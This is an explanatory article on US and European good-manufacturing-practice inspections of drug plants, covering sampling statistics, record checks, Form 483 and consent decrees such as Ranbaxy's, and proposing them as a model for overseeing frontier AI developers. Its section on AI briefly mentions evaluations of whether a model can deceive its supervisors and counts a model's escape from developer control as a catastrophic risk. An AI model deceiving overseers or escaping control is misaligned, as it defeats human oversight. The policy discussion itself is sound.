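# Unannounced drug-plant inspections as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

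## What is good manufacturing practice, and why inspect a process?

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the legally binding rules on how companies make, test and release medicines and keep records of that work. Drug regulators enforce these rules by inspection. Officials can enter a factory without notice, read its records, watch its staff at work and begin steps that halt production until the company fixes the faults. Should governments have a comparable power over the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, particularly over how they test a model and decide to release it?

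Good manufacturing practice (GMP) governs how a factory works, so drug inspectors spend little of their time looking for bad pills. A company can break the rules even when nothing is wrong with its medicine. In the United States the rules are called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, enforces them at plants around the world. Other countries have their own versions. *Health products policy and standards*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), defines GMP as the part of quality management that ensures that products are "consistently produced and controlled" to the standards their use requires.

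### What the rules require

The main US rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), have been amended since and appear in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Much of the text concerns written procedures. A manufacturer must write down how it makes and controls each product. Staff must follow these procedures, document each step as they perform it, and record and justify any departure. They also need continuing training in their own tasks and in GMP.

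Equipment must suit its purpose, and the manufacturer has to clean, maintain and calibrate it on a written schedule. Some processes also need validation, meaning documented trials showing that the process reliably does what the company intends. Every sterilization process for a sterile drug must be validated.

Each product has a master record, in effect the approved recipe, which one person signs and a second person independently checks. Each batch also has its own record, which lists the dates, machines, ingredient lots, weights, test results during production and yield, along with the names of the people who carried out or checked each significant step. If the yield falls outside preset limits and nobody can explain why, the company must investigate that batch and any others the same fault may have affected. The company must keep the records for at least a year after the batch expires,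 and inspectors may read and copy them.

The company's quality unit, which the regulations call the quality control unit, decides whether to release a batch. It is separate from production and has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, procedures and finished product. The unit must review each batch's records against the written procedures before the batch can leave. An unexplained discrepancy in the records can hold up a batch even if its samples passed every laboratory test.

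The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* describes the rules as minimum requirements, flexible enough for each manufacturer to decide how to put the necessary controls in place. The word "current" means that manufacturers must also stay up to date, since equipment that was the best available ten or twenty years ago may fall short today.

### How the rules arose

US law at first controlled drug factories only loosely. In 1902, Congress required makers of serums and vaccines to hold individual licences. In 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had poisoned patients, it required makers of new drugs to have "adequate" manufacturing methods, facilities and controls. According to *God, Motherhood and the Flag*, by the FDA's historian Suzanne White Junod (2004), the agency gave manufacturers no set of questions for judging what was adequate until a second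 disaster forced it to.

In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York shipped 410,000 tablets of sulfathiazole, a drug against bacterial infections. Some days later a doctor complained that the tablets had made a patient dangerously drowsy, and the company's chemists found that the drug was contaminated with phenobarbital, a powerful sedative, according to a 1941 report in *Time* magazine. The FDA's *Time Line* gives a total of nearly 300 deaths and injuries, while Junod gives over 300. Winthrop pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding and paid a fine of $15,800, according to the FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole*.

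*The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) traces modern GMP to this episode. FDA investigators found many control failures in the plant and serious irregularities in Winthrop's attempt to recall the tablets. The agency then required detailed production controls for sulfathiazole, first at Winthrop and then throughout the industry, and this approach became the basis of the standards for all pharmaceuticals. Under the present rules, a mix-up like Winthrop's would have to get past several successive safeguards: an identity test on each ingredient, a second person or a machine checking what goes into the batch, a log of what the equipment last held, and a review of the whole record before release.

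For two decades the FDA lacked a firm legal basis for all this. According to an FDA article from 2012, one of the serious shortcomings of the 1938 law was that it gave the agency no authority to enforce good manufacturing processes. Congress supplied that authority in the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962). Section 101 makes a drug "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to current good manufacturing practice. The amendments also made regular inspections of drug plants mandatory, according to the same article. The adulteration clause remains in the U.S. Code, under *Adulterated drugs and devices*.

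Under the 1962 clause, a drug made in breach of GMP is adulterated even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The FDA explains that such a drug may still meet every specification on its label and may pose minimal risk to the patient. The FDA usually advises people not to interrupt their treatment, because stopping could harm them. Even without direct evidence that the drug is defective, the agency can ask a court to seize it or to order the company to stop violating the rules.

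The clause did not say how the government should check compliance. Congress had ordered the FDA to test and certify insulin in 1941 and penicillin in 1945, and one official wanted to extend certification to all drugs. His colleague Al Barnard, whose account Junod quotes, answered that certification did no more than any other system to ensure a perfect drug supply. He thought the agency needed inspectors who stayed with an operation long enough to learn how it ran and whether it could repeat its process consistently.

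That argument led to the Intensified Drug Inspection Program, in which some inspections lasted nearly a year. One former official said its mission was to get companies to comply or put them out of business. Gerald Vince, who coordinated the program, later said it was right but overdone, because inspectors had spent too much time looking for trivial faults in acceptable firms. He also admitted that he had known almost nothing about assessing the automated laboratory instruments that plants were starting to use, and the FDA began sending its own laboratory staff on inspections. Richard Williams, a former FDA inspector who had moved to a drug company, complained that many inspectors could not answer his questions about the rules. He still wanted strict enforcement, because his company was paying to comply and he hoped its competitors would have to as well. Junod's evidence here comes from interviews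 these men gave many years later, which are good evidence of what they thought inspection was for but much weaker evidence of how well it worked.

### Why testing the finished drug is not enough

The WHO says in *Medicines: Good manufacturing practices* that quality has to be built in during manufacture and "cannot be tested into the product afterwards". It therefore rejects the simpler system of letting companies work as they like and testing what comes out, and part of the reason is statistical.

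Testing a vial for microbes uses it up, so a laboratory can test only a sample of each batch. Suppose a fraction *p* of the vials in a large batch carry microbes that could infect a patient, and the laboratory tests *n* vials chosen at random. The batch passes if all *n* are clean, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of the vials are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, the batch passes with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%.

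| Share of vials contaminated | Chance that a sample of 20 passes | Vials to test for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% | about 3 million |

The FDA's September 2004 guidance on sterile drugs gives the example in the third row, where a lot of 10,000 vials, ten of them contaminated, has a 98% chance of passing a test on 20. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, the laboratory would have to test, and so destroy, about 2,600 vials, a quarter of the lot. The FDA also gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets and would still pass about 90% of the time.

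The last row gives the standard that sterilization has to meet. The 2004 guidance calls for a "sterility assurance level" of 10^-6 or better, which means at most a one-in-a-million chance that a treated unit still holds a living microbe. No company could confirm that by testing finished vials, but it can by studying the process. Staff place carriers loaded with a known number of microbes at the points in the sterilizer that are hardest to heat, put temperature sensors beside them, run the cycle and count how many microbes survive.

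The formula also overstates how well the test detects contamination, because it assumes that the sample is random and that the laboratory never misses a microbe. Contamination often clusters, for example around when a worker reaches in to clear a jam. The guidance therefore calls for samples from the beginning, middle and end of a run and from around any such intervention. Companies can take the samples around interventions only if somebody has recorded when the interventions happened.

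Even testing every unit would find only the substances the laboratory was looking for. In November 2011 the manufacturer ZHP approved a new process for making valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. According to an FDA warning letter reported by BioPharm International, the company did not adequately assess whether the new process could form impurities that damage DNA. In June 2018 a customer noticed an unexplained peak in a chemical analysis, which turned out to be NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Testing more samples in the intervening years would not have helped if nobody was testing for NDMA. The review of the process change was the place to catch the problem, but ZHP did review the change and approved it. The FDA later planned to examine impurity controls more closely when inspecting plants that make active ingredients.

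GMP still requires laboratory tests on every batch before release, but it treats a passing result as one piece of evidence among several. The next section describes how officials gather the other evidence on site.

### AI models, from training to release

A frontier AI model consists largely of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running enormous quantities of text, code and images through the model and gradually adjusting the weights so that the outputs improve. This is usually followed by fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. No engineer writes the resulting abilities line by line,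 so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as large systems that people reuse across many applications. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, defines frontier models more precisely. It was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a developer would need nearly four months to do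 that much arithmetic. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might check whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, break into a computer network unaided, or deceive the people supervising it. Such tests matter most for catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control.

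A safety framework is a developer's written rules for identifying severe risks, testing for them and deciding whether to release or use a model. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, and how the developer uses outside assessors.

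A developer usually starts by training a model and running early evaluations. It compares the results with its thresholds and adds safeguards where needed, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running filters that block them. The company's own staff often begin using the model for programming and research at this stage, before any customer can. SB 53 treats this internal use as a separate source of risk. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, by default every three months.

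Release, or deployment, means making the model available to outsiders for their own use. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot take them back once published. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report by the time of release. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. Developers often keep training a model after its release. A substantially modified version needs a new report, and each large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a change is substantial.

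## What happens when inspectors arrive without notice?

The FDA inspects drug plants for three main reasons. Routine inspections, also called surveillance inspections, check whether a company is generally following the rules. Pre-approval inspections are part of reviewing an application to sell a new product. For-cause inspections follow a sign of serious trouble, such as a complaint about a drug. The basic steps are the same in all three, according to the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2026 Chapter 5* (2026).

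### Before the visit

Inspectors prepare by reading the plant's earlier inspection reports and its record of complaints and recalls. They cannot phone ahead of an unannounced inspection to ask whether the plant will be open, so they check its registration, website and posted hours. If an employee has offered information in confidence, the FDA recommends that two inspectors interview the person, preferably face to face. They ask how the person knows the allegations are true, whether there is proof and, at the end, why the person has come forward. Afterward, they refer to the source by a code name or number. At the plant, they raise the subject of the complaint without revealing who made it.

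### At the door

On arrival, each inspector shows credentials to the most senior person on site, and the team presents a signed Form 482, the written Notice of Inspection. The manager may write down names and credential numbers but may not photocopy the credentials. The inspectors explain why they have come and accept an employee escort if the company offers one. They can sign the visitors' book, but the FDA does not authorize them to sign liability waivers or letters about access to confidential information.

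Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medicines, gives inspectors the power to enter. It is in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, and it covers any factory, warehouse or other establishment where a company makes, packs or holds drugs for interstate commerce. Inspectors must enter at "reasonable times", which usually means business hours, according to Open Casebook's *Durovic v. Palmer*, although the court rejected Durovic's argument that an inspection outside those hours was unlawful.

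For medicines, the inspection covers "all things therein" that bear on whether the company is breaking the Act, including records, files, processes and controls. Congress excluded financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, and some research data. An inspector can therefore ask about the qualifications of the chemist who tested a batch, but not what the company charged for the batch.

Inspectors can also see trade secrets. The FDA must keep these confidential, and an official who discloses them without authority may be committing a crime. Inspectors may not leave records on a car seat, read them on public transport where others could see them, or paste them into a translation tool that the agency has not approved. A company can mark its documents as confidential, but the mark alone does not oblige the agency to treat them that way.

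### On the factory floor

The inspectors usually hold an opening meeting and walk through the plant as early as they can. If someone has alleged that workers fill in production records after the event, the inspectors can hand over Form 482 and go to the production line first, so that they see the records before staff have time to update them.

On their tour of the plant, inspectors note how materials move, how staff work and how the company collects its data. They also visit the areas where it investigates failures, reworks products and keeps returned or quarantined goods. They take photographs without asking permission, because the FDA regards photography as part of its authority to inspect. They rarely enter sterile rooms, which a visitor could contaminate, and generally watch from outside.

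A large plant has far more records than a small team can read, so inspectors have to choose what to examine. The FDA's program for routine drug inspections divides a plant's work into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labeling, and laboratory controls. A full inspection covers at least four of them and a shorter one at least two, always including quality. Inspectors choose the other systems based on the company's history and the reason for the visit, and they can follow up on trouble they notice elsewhere if they have time.

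Interviews help the inspectors find out whether staff understand and follow the written procedures. They also help establish who had the duty and the power to detect, prevent and correct a fault, which the FDA considers as important as documenting the fault itself. The inspectors may ask who chose the equipment, who can reject a batch, and who turned down a request for money to fix the problem.

At least once a day, the inspectors meet managers to discuss what they have found. Managers can use these meetings to clear up misunderstandings or report corrections they have already made. The inspectors explain what is wrong, but they do not act as consultants on how to fix it, and they do not discuss other companies.

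If inspectors find evidence of a crime, they continue the inspection as normal and tell their supervisor, and the FDA can pass the evidence to its criminal investigators. The FDA does not allow an inspection whose only purpose is to gather evidence for a criminal case.

### From a released batch back to the raw data

Suppose the inspectors pick a batch of tablets that the quality unit released in March. They start with the release signature and work backwards. The batch record should show that somebody reviewed it before that signature. It should also lead to a laboratory report, which might give the tablets' strength as 98.6% of the labeled amount.

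That figure probably came from a chromatograph, an instrument that separates a dissolved sample into its components and plots each one as a peak. The area under a peak indicates how much of the substance is present. The laboratory should therefore hold the plots themselves, the settings the software used to measure the peaks, the weight of each sample and the instrument's log of every run.

The inspectors check whether the laboratory's records agree with one another. An analyst cannot have injected a sample into the instrument before preparing it, and whoever signed for the test should have been at work that day. If the log shows eight injections and the report accounts for only six, the laboratory has to explain the other two.

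The missing injections matter because every measurement has some error. Suppose a substandard batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the laboratory runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first pass, its chance of a pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The reported result would be a genuine measurement, so an inspector could discover the problem only by finding the earlier failed tests.

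### How inspectors find falsified records

To regulators, data integrity means that records must be complete, original, accurate and attributable to the person who made them. In a computerized laboratory, much of the evidence comes from the audit trail, an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each record. It can reveal a deleted test, or a failing result that became a pass after somebody adjusted the settings. The log is much less useful if analysts share a password, or if they can switch it off or reset the clock, so inspectors check for these problems too.

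Paper records need their own controls. A controlled notebook has numbered pages, and the company tracks who has it, so a missing page is easy to spot. With loose sheets or private notebooks, a worker can write down the real figure first and later enter a more acceptable one in the official record.

Inspectors also look in the trash. At a plant in Waluj, India, belonging to the drug maker Wockhardt, they found unofficial records for about 75 batches of injectable drugs, torn in half in a waste area. According to the FDA's July 2013 warning letter to the company, these papers showed that many of the batches had failed a visual check for defects, while the official records showed the same batches passing.

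Some techniques are very simple. The FDA suggests holding an original document up to a light to look for writing under correction fluid. An inspector can also press a flashlight against the whited-out side and photograph the back of the page, which produces a mirror image of the hidden text. These methods work only on the original, because a photocopy would show only the altered version.

Inspectors at drug plants normally watch an employee operate the company's computers rather than doing it themselves. They ask questions and request copies of the data, along with the search parameters used to produce them. The FDA tells them to assume that nobody has validated the search, since a programming error could leave records out. Having an employee operate the computer reduces the risk that an inspector will accidentally alter the company's data, but it also means that the company under inspection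 runs the searches, so inspectors need to know enough about the system to notice when a search is too narrow.

Inspectors treat electronic files as evidence from the moment they receive them. They scan the files for viruses, make a working copy for analysis and keep the original copy unaltered, sealing it in an envelope if it came on a disk or drive. They also compare copies of records with the source so they can later testify that the two match.

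The inspectors take samples of the drug only if a laboratory result would help confirm a suspected violation, or if their instructions call for it. The company can still be in violation if a sample passes, because the 1962 adulteration clause also covers how the plant operates.

### Form 483, the reply and the classification

Before they leave, the inspectors give management a Form 483 listing any significant objectionable conditions. Section 704, as codified, requires a written report only on filth, decomposition and unsanitary conditions that may have contaminated a product or made it harmful. In practice the form covers more, including faulty production controls and poor record keeping.

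The inspectors rank their observations by significance and give the scale of each one, for example that two of the 50 records they examined had a particular fault. The FDA advises them to ask "So what?" about each observation. They raise doubtful points only in conversation, but still include them in the inspection report, and a later team may check them.

Form 483 lists the inspectors' observations and carries a notice that they "do not represent a final agency determination". Inspectors are not allowed to call a condition a violation, because the agency decides that later, after considering all the evidence. A company can dispute the observations during the inspection or in writing afterwards.

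Companies don't have to reply in writing, but the FDA tells managers that an adequate response within 15 business days of the end of the inspection may affect whether it takes further action. A promise to correct a fault carries less weight than proof that it has been corrected. When inspectors note a company's corrections on the form, they distinguish between "reported corrected, not verified" and "corrected and verified".

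The inspectors then write an establishment inspection report, with photographs and copies of records as exhibits. They must keep to the facts and leave out opinions about what the agency should do next. They can write a short summary for routine domestic inspections that found little wrong, but first inspections, most foreign inspections and those likely to lead to enforcement need a full report.

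The inspectors also suggest a conclusion, and the agency settles on one of three classifications:

| Classification | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No action indicated | The inspectors found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to pursue. |
| Voluntary action indicated | They found objectionable conditions, but the agency leaves the company to correct them without formal action. |
| Official action indicated | The conditions are serious enough for the agency's staff to recommend formal action, which can range from a warning letter to a court case. |

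A company can therefore receive a Form 483 and still face no formal action. If a plant has had several clean inspections in a row, the FDA recommends sending a different inspector, or at least a different lead inspector, to bring another point of view.

### If the company delays, limits or refuses the inspection

If a manager refuses to let them in, the inspectors point out the relevant sections of the law, leave the completed Form 482, then go away and call their supervisor. The agency can then seek an inspection warrant from a court, and anyone who defies the warrant risks being held in contempt.

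Historically, the FDA has rarely sought warrants for inspections. Fleder, then director of the Justice Department's Office of Consumer Litigation, reported that the agency had asked for them in only twelve of more than 20,000 inspections in fiscal year 1988. That figure does not show that the other companies cooperated fully, since managers can obstruct an inspection without refusing it. According to AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices*, companies had been accused of limiting access to their plants, especially during unannounced inspections, and of withholding or delaying records.

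Congress responded in 2012 with section 501(j) of the Act. A drug now counts as adulterated if the plant's owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit one. The company cannot lawfully sell an adulterated drug, so AgencyIQ describes the provision as a powerful bargaining tool. The FDA need not prove that the records it could not see would have revealed a fault.

Whether a holdup counts as a delay depends partly on the company's explanation. The FDA accepts that managers may need time to compile a large volume of records or translate them into English, but managers risk breaching section 501(j) if they hold up records without a reasonable explanation. They may decline to give information that no law or regulation specifically requires. The FDA gives companies further guidance in *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug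 or Device* (2024), which revises a 2014 document.

### Demanding records from a distance

The FDA can also examine records without visiting the plant. Section 704(a)(4) requires a drug manufacturer to send the agency, on request, any records that inspectors could have examined on site, either before a visit or instead of one. The U.S. Code requires the agency to describe the records and explain why it wants them. The company must reply within a "reasonable timeframe" and bear the cost. The FDA can use the records to meet the requirements of a pre-approval or routine inspection, but it can still visit.

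Requesting records remotely saves travel and lets inspectors arrive better prepared. But the company also learns which records interest the agency and gets time to prepare its answer. An official at a desk can spot a weak procedure or an inconsistency between documents, but cannot watch a worker fill in a batch record or find torn papers in a waste area.

In December 2022 Congress clarified the FDA's separate power to inspect sites that run, or hold records of, studies supporting a drug's approval. These sites must give the FDA access to the data and to the electronic systems in which they hold, process or analyze it. If an inspection meets certain criteria, FDA staff may use the company's database directly, with read-only access.

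### Plants outside the United States

Section 704 does not apply abroad, according to the law firm Sidley's note *U.S. FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025). The FDA therefore usually coordinates with the local health authority before a visit. Its inspectors show their credentials but do not issue Form 482. They also cannot use a US warrant if a plant refuses them entry, but the plant may then lose access to the American market because the FDA can have its products stopped at the border.

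The FDA gives no notice of most routine domestic drug inspections. When it does announce one, it generally gives at least five days' notice and tells its staff not to present the call as making an appointment. Foreign plants have traditionally had much longer to prepare, up to 12 weeks, according to *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), a note by the law firm Cooley. Inspectors going abroad may need visas, interpreters and help with travel, and any of these arrangements can reveal a visit in advance.

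The FDA has experimented with surprise visits in India and China, which together have more than a third of the foreign establishments supplying the US market. According to Cooley, the agency launched this pilot program in 2014, paused it in 2015 and restarted it in 2021 with money from Congress. Eglovitch and Mezher (2025) noted in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* that the agency reportedly paused the program again after laying off thousands of staff on April 1, 2025. Many of those laid off had arranged inspections and travel.

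On May 6, 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign plants making food, essential medicines and other medical products. Commissioner Martin Makary said that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The agency was conducting about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year across all the products it regulates. It found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign companies usually had a warning. The difference suggests that foreign plants need scrutiny, but it doesn't show how notice affects what inspectors find, because the foreign plants may have been worse or the FDA may have picked riskier ones to visit.

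The FDA also said it would clarify its policies so that inspectors refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. An executive order the day before had called for more inspections of foreign drug plants, funded by higher fees on those plants, and for annual inspection figures by country and manufacturer. But Eglovitch and Mezher pointed out that the agency had not said how many surprise visits it planned, or whether any would be outside India and China. The agency was also short of inspectors and still working through a backlog from the COVID-19 pandemic. Makary expected shorter trips to allow more inspections with the same resources.

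The FDA had not fully updated its written instructions to reflect the change by the following year. In its 2026 manual, the agency still describes advance notice as its usual practice abroad, because of travel arrangements, visas and the high cost of foreign inspections.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, national authorities inspect drug plants under shared rules. Article 111 of the EU's main medicines directive (2001/83/EC) allows them to arrive unannounced if necessary, but they normally give notice of routine visits. They grade each deficiency as critical, major or other. If the plant complies with good manufacturing practice, they issue a certificate within 90 days of the inspection.

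The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency grades deficiencies in the same way. It also announces most routine inspections, though it can inspect at short notice or without notice. Agreements with the EU and the UK let the FDA rely on their inspections of plants in their own territory, so it often doesn't need to send its own team.

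## How does an inspection stop production, and how does a plant restart?

A US drug inspector who finds a filthy plant cannot order it to close. Section 704 of the Act lets inspectors enter a plant but not stop production. Federal district courts can issue injunctions to restrain violations of the Act under 21 U.S.C. 332. The FDA says it cannot force a company to recall a drug, although it can warn the public.

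An inspection can still lead to a halt in several ways, which differ in who decides and how soon the decision takes effect.

| Route | Who decides | On what basis | How fast | How the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt | The company | Its own judgment, often after a bad inspection | At once | Nothing to contest |
| Warning letter | FDA | The inspection report and the company's reply | Can take months | Written reply |
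| Withheld approvals | FDA | Violations the company has not corrected | When an application comes up for decision | Show that the plant complies |
| Import alert (foreign plants) | FDA | The drugs appear to breach GMP | Can take months | Show that the plant complies |
| Seizure | Federal court | A complaint that particular goods break the law | Before any trial | File a claim, then go to trial |
| Injunction | Federal court | Evidence at a hearing or trial | Days in an emergency, otherwise much longer | Hearing, trial and appeal |
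| Suspension of a biologics licence | FDA commissioner | Grounds for revoking the licence, plus a danger to health | At once | Revocation proceedings, with a chance of a hearing |
| Suspension of a food facility's registration | FDA commissioner | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | At once | Informal hearing within two business days |
| Suspension of an EU or UK manufacturing licence | National regulator | Breach of GMP | Can be at once | National appeal procedures |

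### Letters, withheld approvals and import alerts

Managers sometimes stop production before the FDA has decided anything. They know that the agency may later declare their drugs adulterated and go to court, and that a voluntary halt lets them control the timetable.

In a warning letter, the FDA lists the main violations, tells the company that its drugs are adulterated and asks for a reply within 15 working days, but it does not order the plant to stop production. In *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), a warning letter to an Indian maker of cancer drugs, the FDA said it might also withhold approval of new applications naming the plant until it had confirmed that the company had corrected the faults. A company can then keep making its existing products at the plant but may be unable to launch new ones from it. The FDA also asked Intas to contact its Drug Shortages Staff before doing anything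 likely to disrupt supply.

An import alert can cut off a foreign plant's American sales without involving a judge, though the plant can still make drugs for other countries. The law lets officials refuse a drug that appears to breach GMP without first proving the breach. Under an alert, border officials can detain each shipment without examining it, and the company must show that the plant complies before the FDA lifts the alert.

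### Seizures and injunctions

A seizure case is formally a case against the drugs. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, the government files a complaint and obtains a warrant, and US marshals take control of the drugs. An owner who wants them back must file a sworn claim and then answer the complaint within 20 days. If nobody files a claim, the government wins by default. The court may let the owner bring the drugs into compliance, but the owner must post a bond and pay for FDA staff to supervise the work.

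Marshals can seize every FDA-regulated product on a site, but a seizure does not stop the company from making more. To stop production, the government needs an injunction, a court order directed at the company and usually at its managers too. The FDA refers the case to the Justice Department, which takes it to court. The agency favors an injunction when there is a current danger to health, the company has refused to carry out an adequate recall, or it has left chronic faults uncorrected despite earlier warnings.

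In an emergency, the government can request a temporary restraining order, and a judge may consider the request without the company present. The order lasts ten days, and the court can extend it for ten more. A preliminary injunction requires a full hearing and can remain in force until the case ends. To win a permanent injunction at trial, the government must show that each element of its case is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

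The evidence also has to be recent. If the case takes too long to prepare, inspectors may have to return to the plant to confirm that the violations continue, which delays the case further.

The government rarely seeks injunctions against drug manufacturers. *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (Weinman, Oyster and Band, 2020) counted 93 injunction cases under the Act between January 2013 and mid-November 2020. The government had won an injunction in 86 of them, and five were still in court. Only five of the 93 concerned GMP at human-drug manufacturers other than compounders, which mix drugs to order. Most of the others concerned food and dietary supplements.

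Weinman and colleagues suggest that inspections and warning letters may have persuaded drug companies to comply without a court case. That is plausible, but the number of court cases would also be low if the FDA were avoiding cases that take a lot of staff time to prepare and then monitor. The agency had the same difficulty in the 1940s, when one of its lawyers said it was "loath" to use injunctions. In the first ten years of the 1938 Act, the government brought 153 injunction cases and 19,348 seizures.

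### Restarting under a consent decree: Ranbaxy

Most injunction cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that binds the company as a court order once a judge approves it. The government usually proposes the terms before it files the case, and the FDA treats many of them as non-negotiable.

The Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy agreed to a consent decree in January 2012. The FDA had placed its plants at Dewas and Paonta Sahib under an import alert in September 2008. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency had warned that Ranbaxy repeatedly violated good manufacturing practice and falsified information in its drug applications.

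The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) records that Ranbaxy consented without admitting or denying the allegations. It names three executives as defendants, two of whom took their posts after the alleged conduct. The FDA prefers to name people with the authority to correct the faults, because this gives them a personal reason to do so and prevents them from later claiming the order did not apply to them.

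The decree barred Ranbaxy from making drugs at Paonta Sahib and Dewas until both plants fully complied with GMP, according to the law firm Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Forfeits Exclusivity for Three ANDAs Under Consent Decree* (2012) describes the ban as covering drugs for the US market. Within 30 days, Ranbaxy had to hire a data integrity expert with no personal or financial ties to the company apart from the consulting contract. The expert had to find every untrue statement and unreliable result in the drug applications that relied on data from the two plants. According to the Department of Justice, Ranbaxy had to withdraw any application that contained false data.

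Ranbaxy also had to change how it handled data. It had 75 days to set up a worldwide telephone line for staff to report suspected violations, anonymously if they wished. Within 120 days, it had to open a US Office of Data Reliability, whose head could block any drug application before it reached the FDA. If the head recommended dismissing an employee or withdrawing an application, the FDA had to be told within five days. The company also had to keep a written corrective plan describing how it would ensure the integrity of the data in its applications.

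According to Drug Topics, a third party had to audit and approve the manufacturing improvements before the FDA would inspect again. The agency then inspects the plant itself. Under most such decrees, production can resume only after the FDA tells the company that it appears to be in compliance. An outside auditor keeps visiting after the restart and sends each report to both the company and the agency. After at least five years of continuous compliance, a company can normally ask the court to end the decree without government opposition.

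The company pays for all these experts and auditors. Most decrees also set damages in advance for any later breach. Under a typical formula described by Weinman and colleagues, the company owes up to $20,000 for each day a violation continues, a further daily charge for each violation, and at least the retail value of the drugs involved. Some companies have also had to hand over past profits. The largest such payment was $500 million, from Schering-Plough in 2002. Ranbaxy paid $500 million in May 2013, but to settle separate criminal and civil charges.

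A decree's "letter shutdown" clause also lets the FDA order the company to stop production by sending a letter, without further court approval. The agency lacks this power without a decree. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows how quickly this can work. Inspectors issued a Form 483 at Ranbaxy's plant in Toansa on January 11, 2014, and the agency barred the plant from supplying the US market 12 days later.

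At another Ranbaxy plant, in Mohali, the FDA acted more slowly. It sent its letter in September 2013, nine months after the most recent Form 483, and let the plant resume production in March 2017, three and a half years later. By then Sun Pharma had bought Ranbaxy and taken on its obligations under the decree. In May 2023, the FDA sent Sun another letter about non-compliance at Mohali.

Some companies do not survive long enough to benefit from a restart. Cantrell Drug Company, an American compounder, corrected its faults and received permission to resume production five months after its 2018 decree, but it had already declared bankruptcy and soon shut down.

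### Suspending a licence: Chiron's flu vaccine

The FDA can act faster against makers of biologics, a class of medicines that includes vaccines and blood products. The commissioner can suspend the biologics licence these companies need if there are grounds for revoking it and a danger to health, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. FDA's *Enforcement Actions (CBER)* calls suspension a "summary action" with immediate effect. The company must notify its distributors and give the FDA complete delivery records. The commissioner then either moves to revoke the licence or, if the company agrees, delays revocation while the two sides resolve the problem. To get the licence back, the company must show that it complies and pass any inspection the FDA considers necessary, according to eCFR's *§ 601.9 Licenses; reissuance*.

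In 2011, Congress gave the FDA a similar power over food. The commissioner can suspend a food facility's registration, which bars it from selling food in the United States. The FDA has neither power over a factory that makes only ordinary tablets.

In the European Union, every drug manufacturer needs an authorisation, and Article 118 of the main medicines directive lets national authorities suspend it for breaches of GMP. They must give reasons and tell the company how to appeal. The UK regulator used its equivalent power in 2004 against Chiron, a Californian company that made the flu vaccine Fluvirin in Liverpool. That autumn, Chiron was due to supply 46 to 48 million of the 100 million doses ordered for the United States, according to CIDRAP's *Half of US flu vaccine supply suddenly not available*.

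The FDA had already sent the plant a warning letter after a 1999 inspection, and in 2001 and 2003 it found that conditions were improving but some faults remained, according to CIDRAP's *FDA mishandled Chiron vaccine problems, congressman says*.

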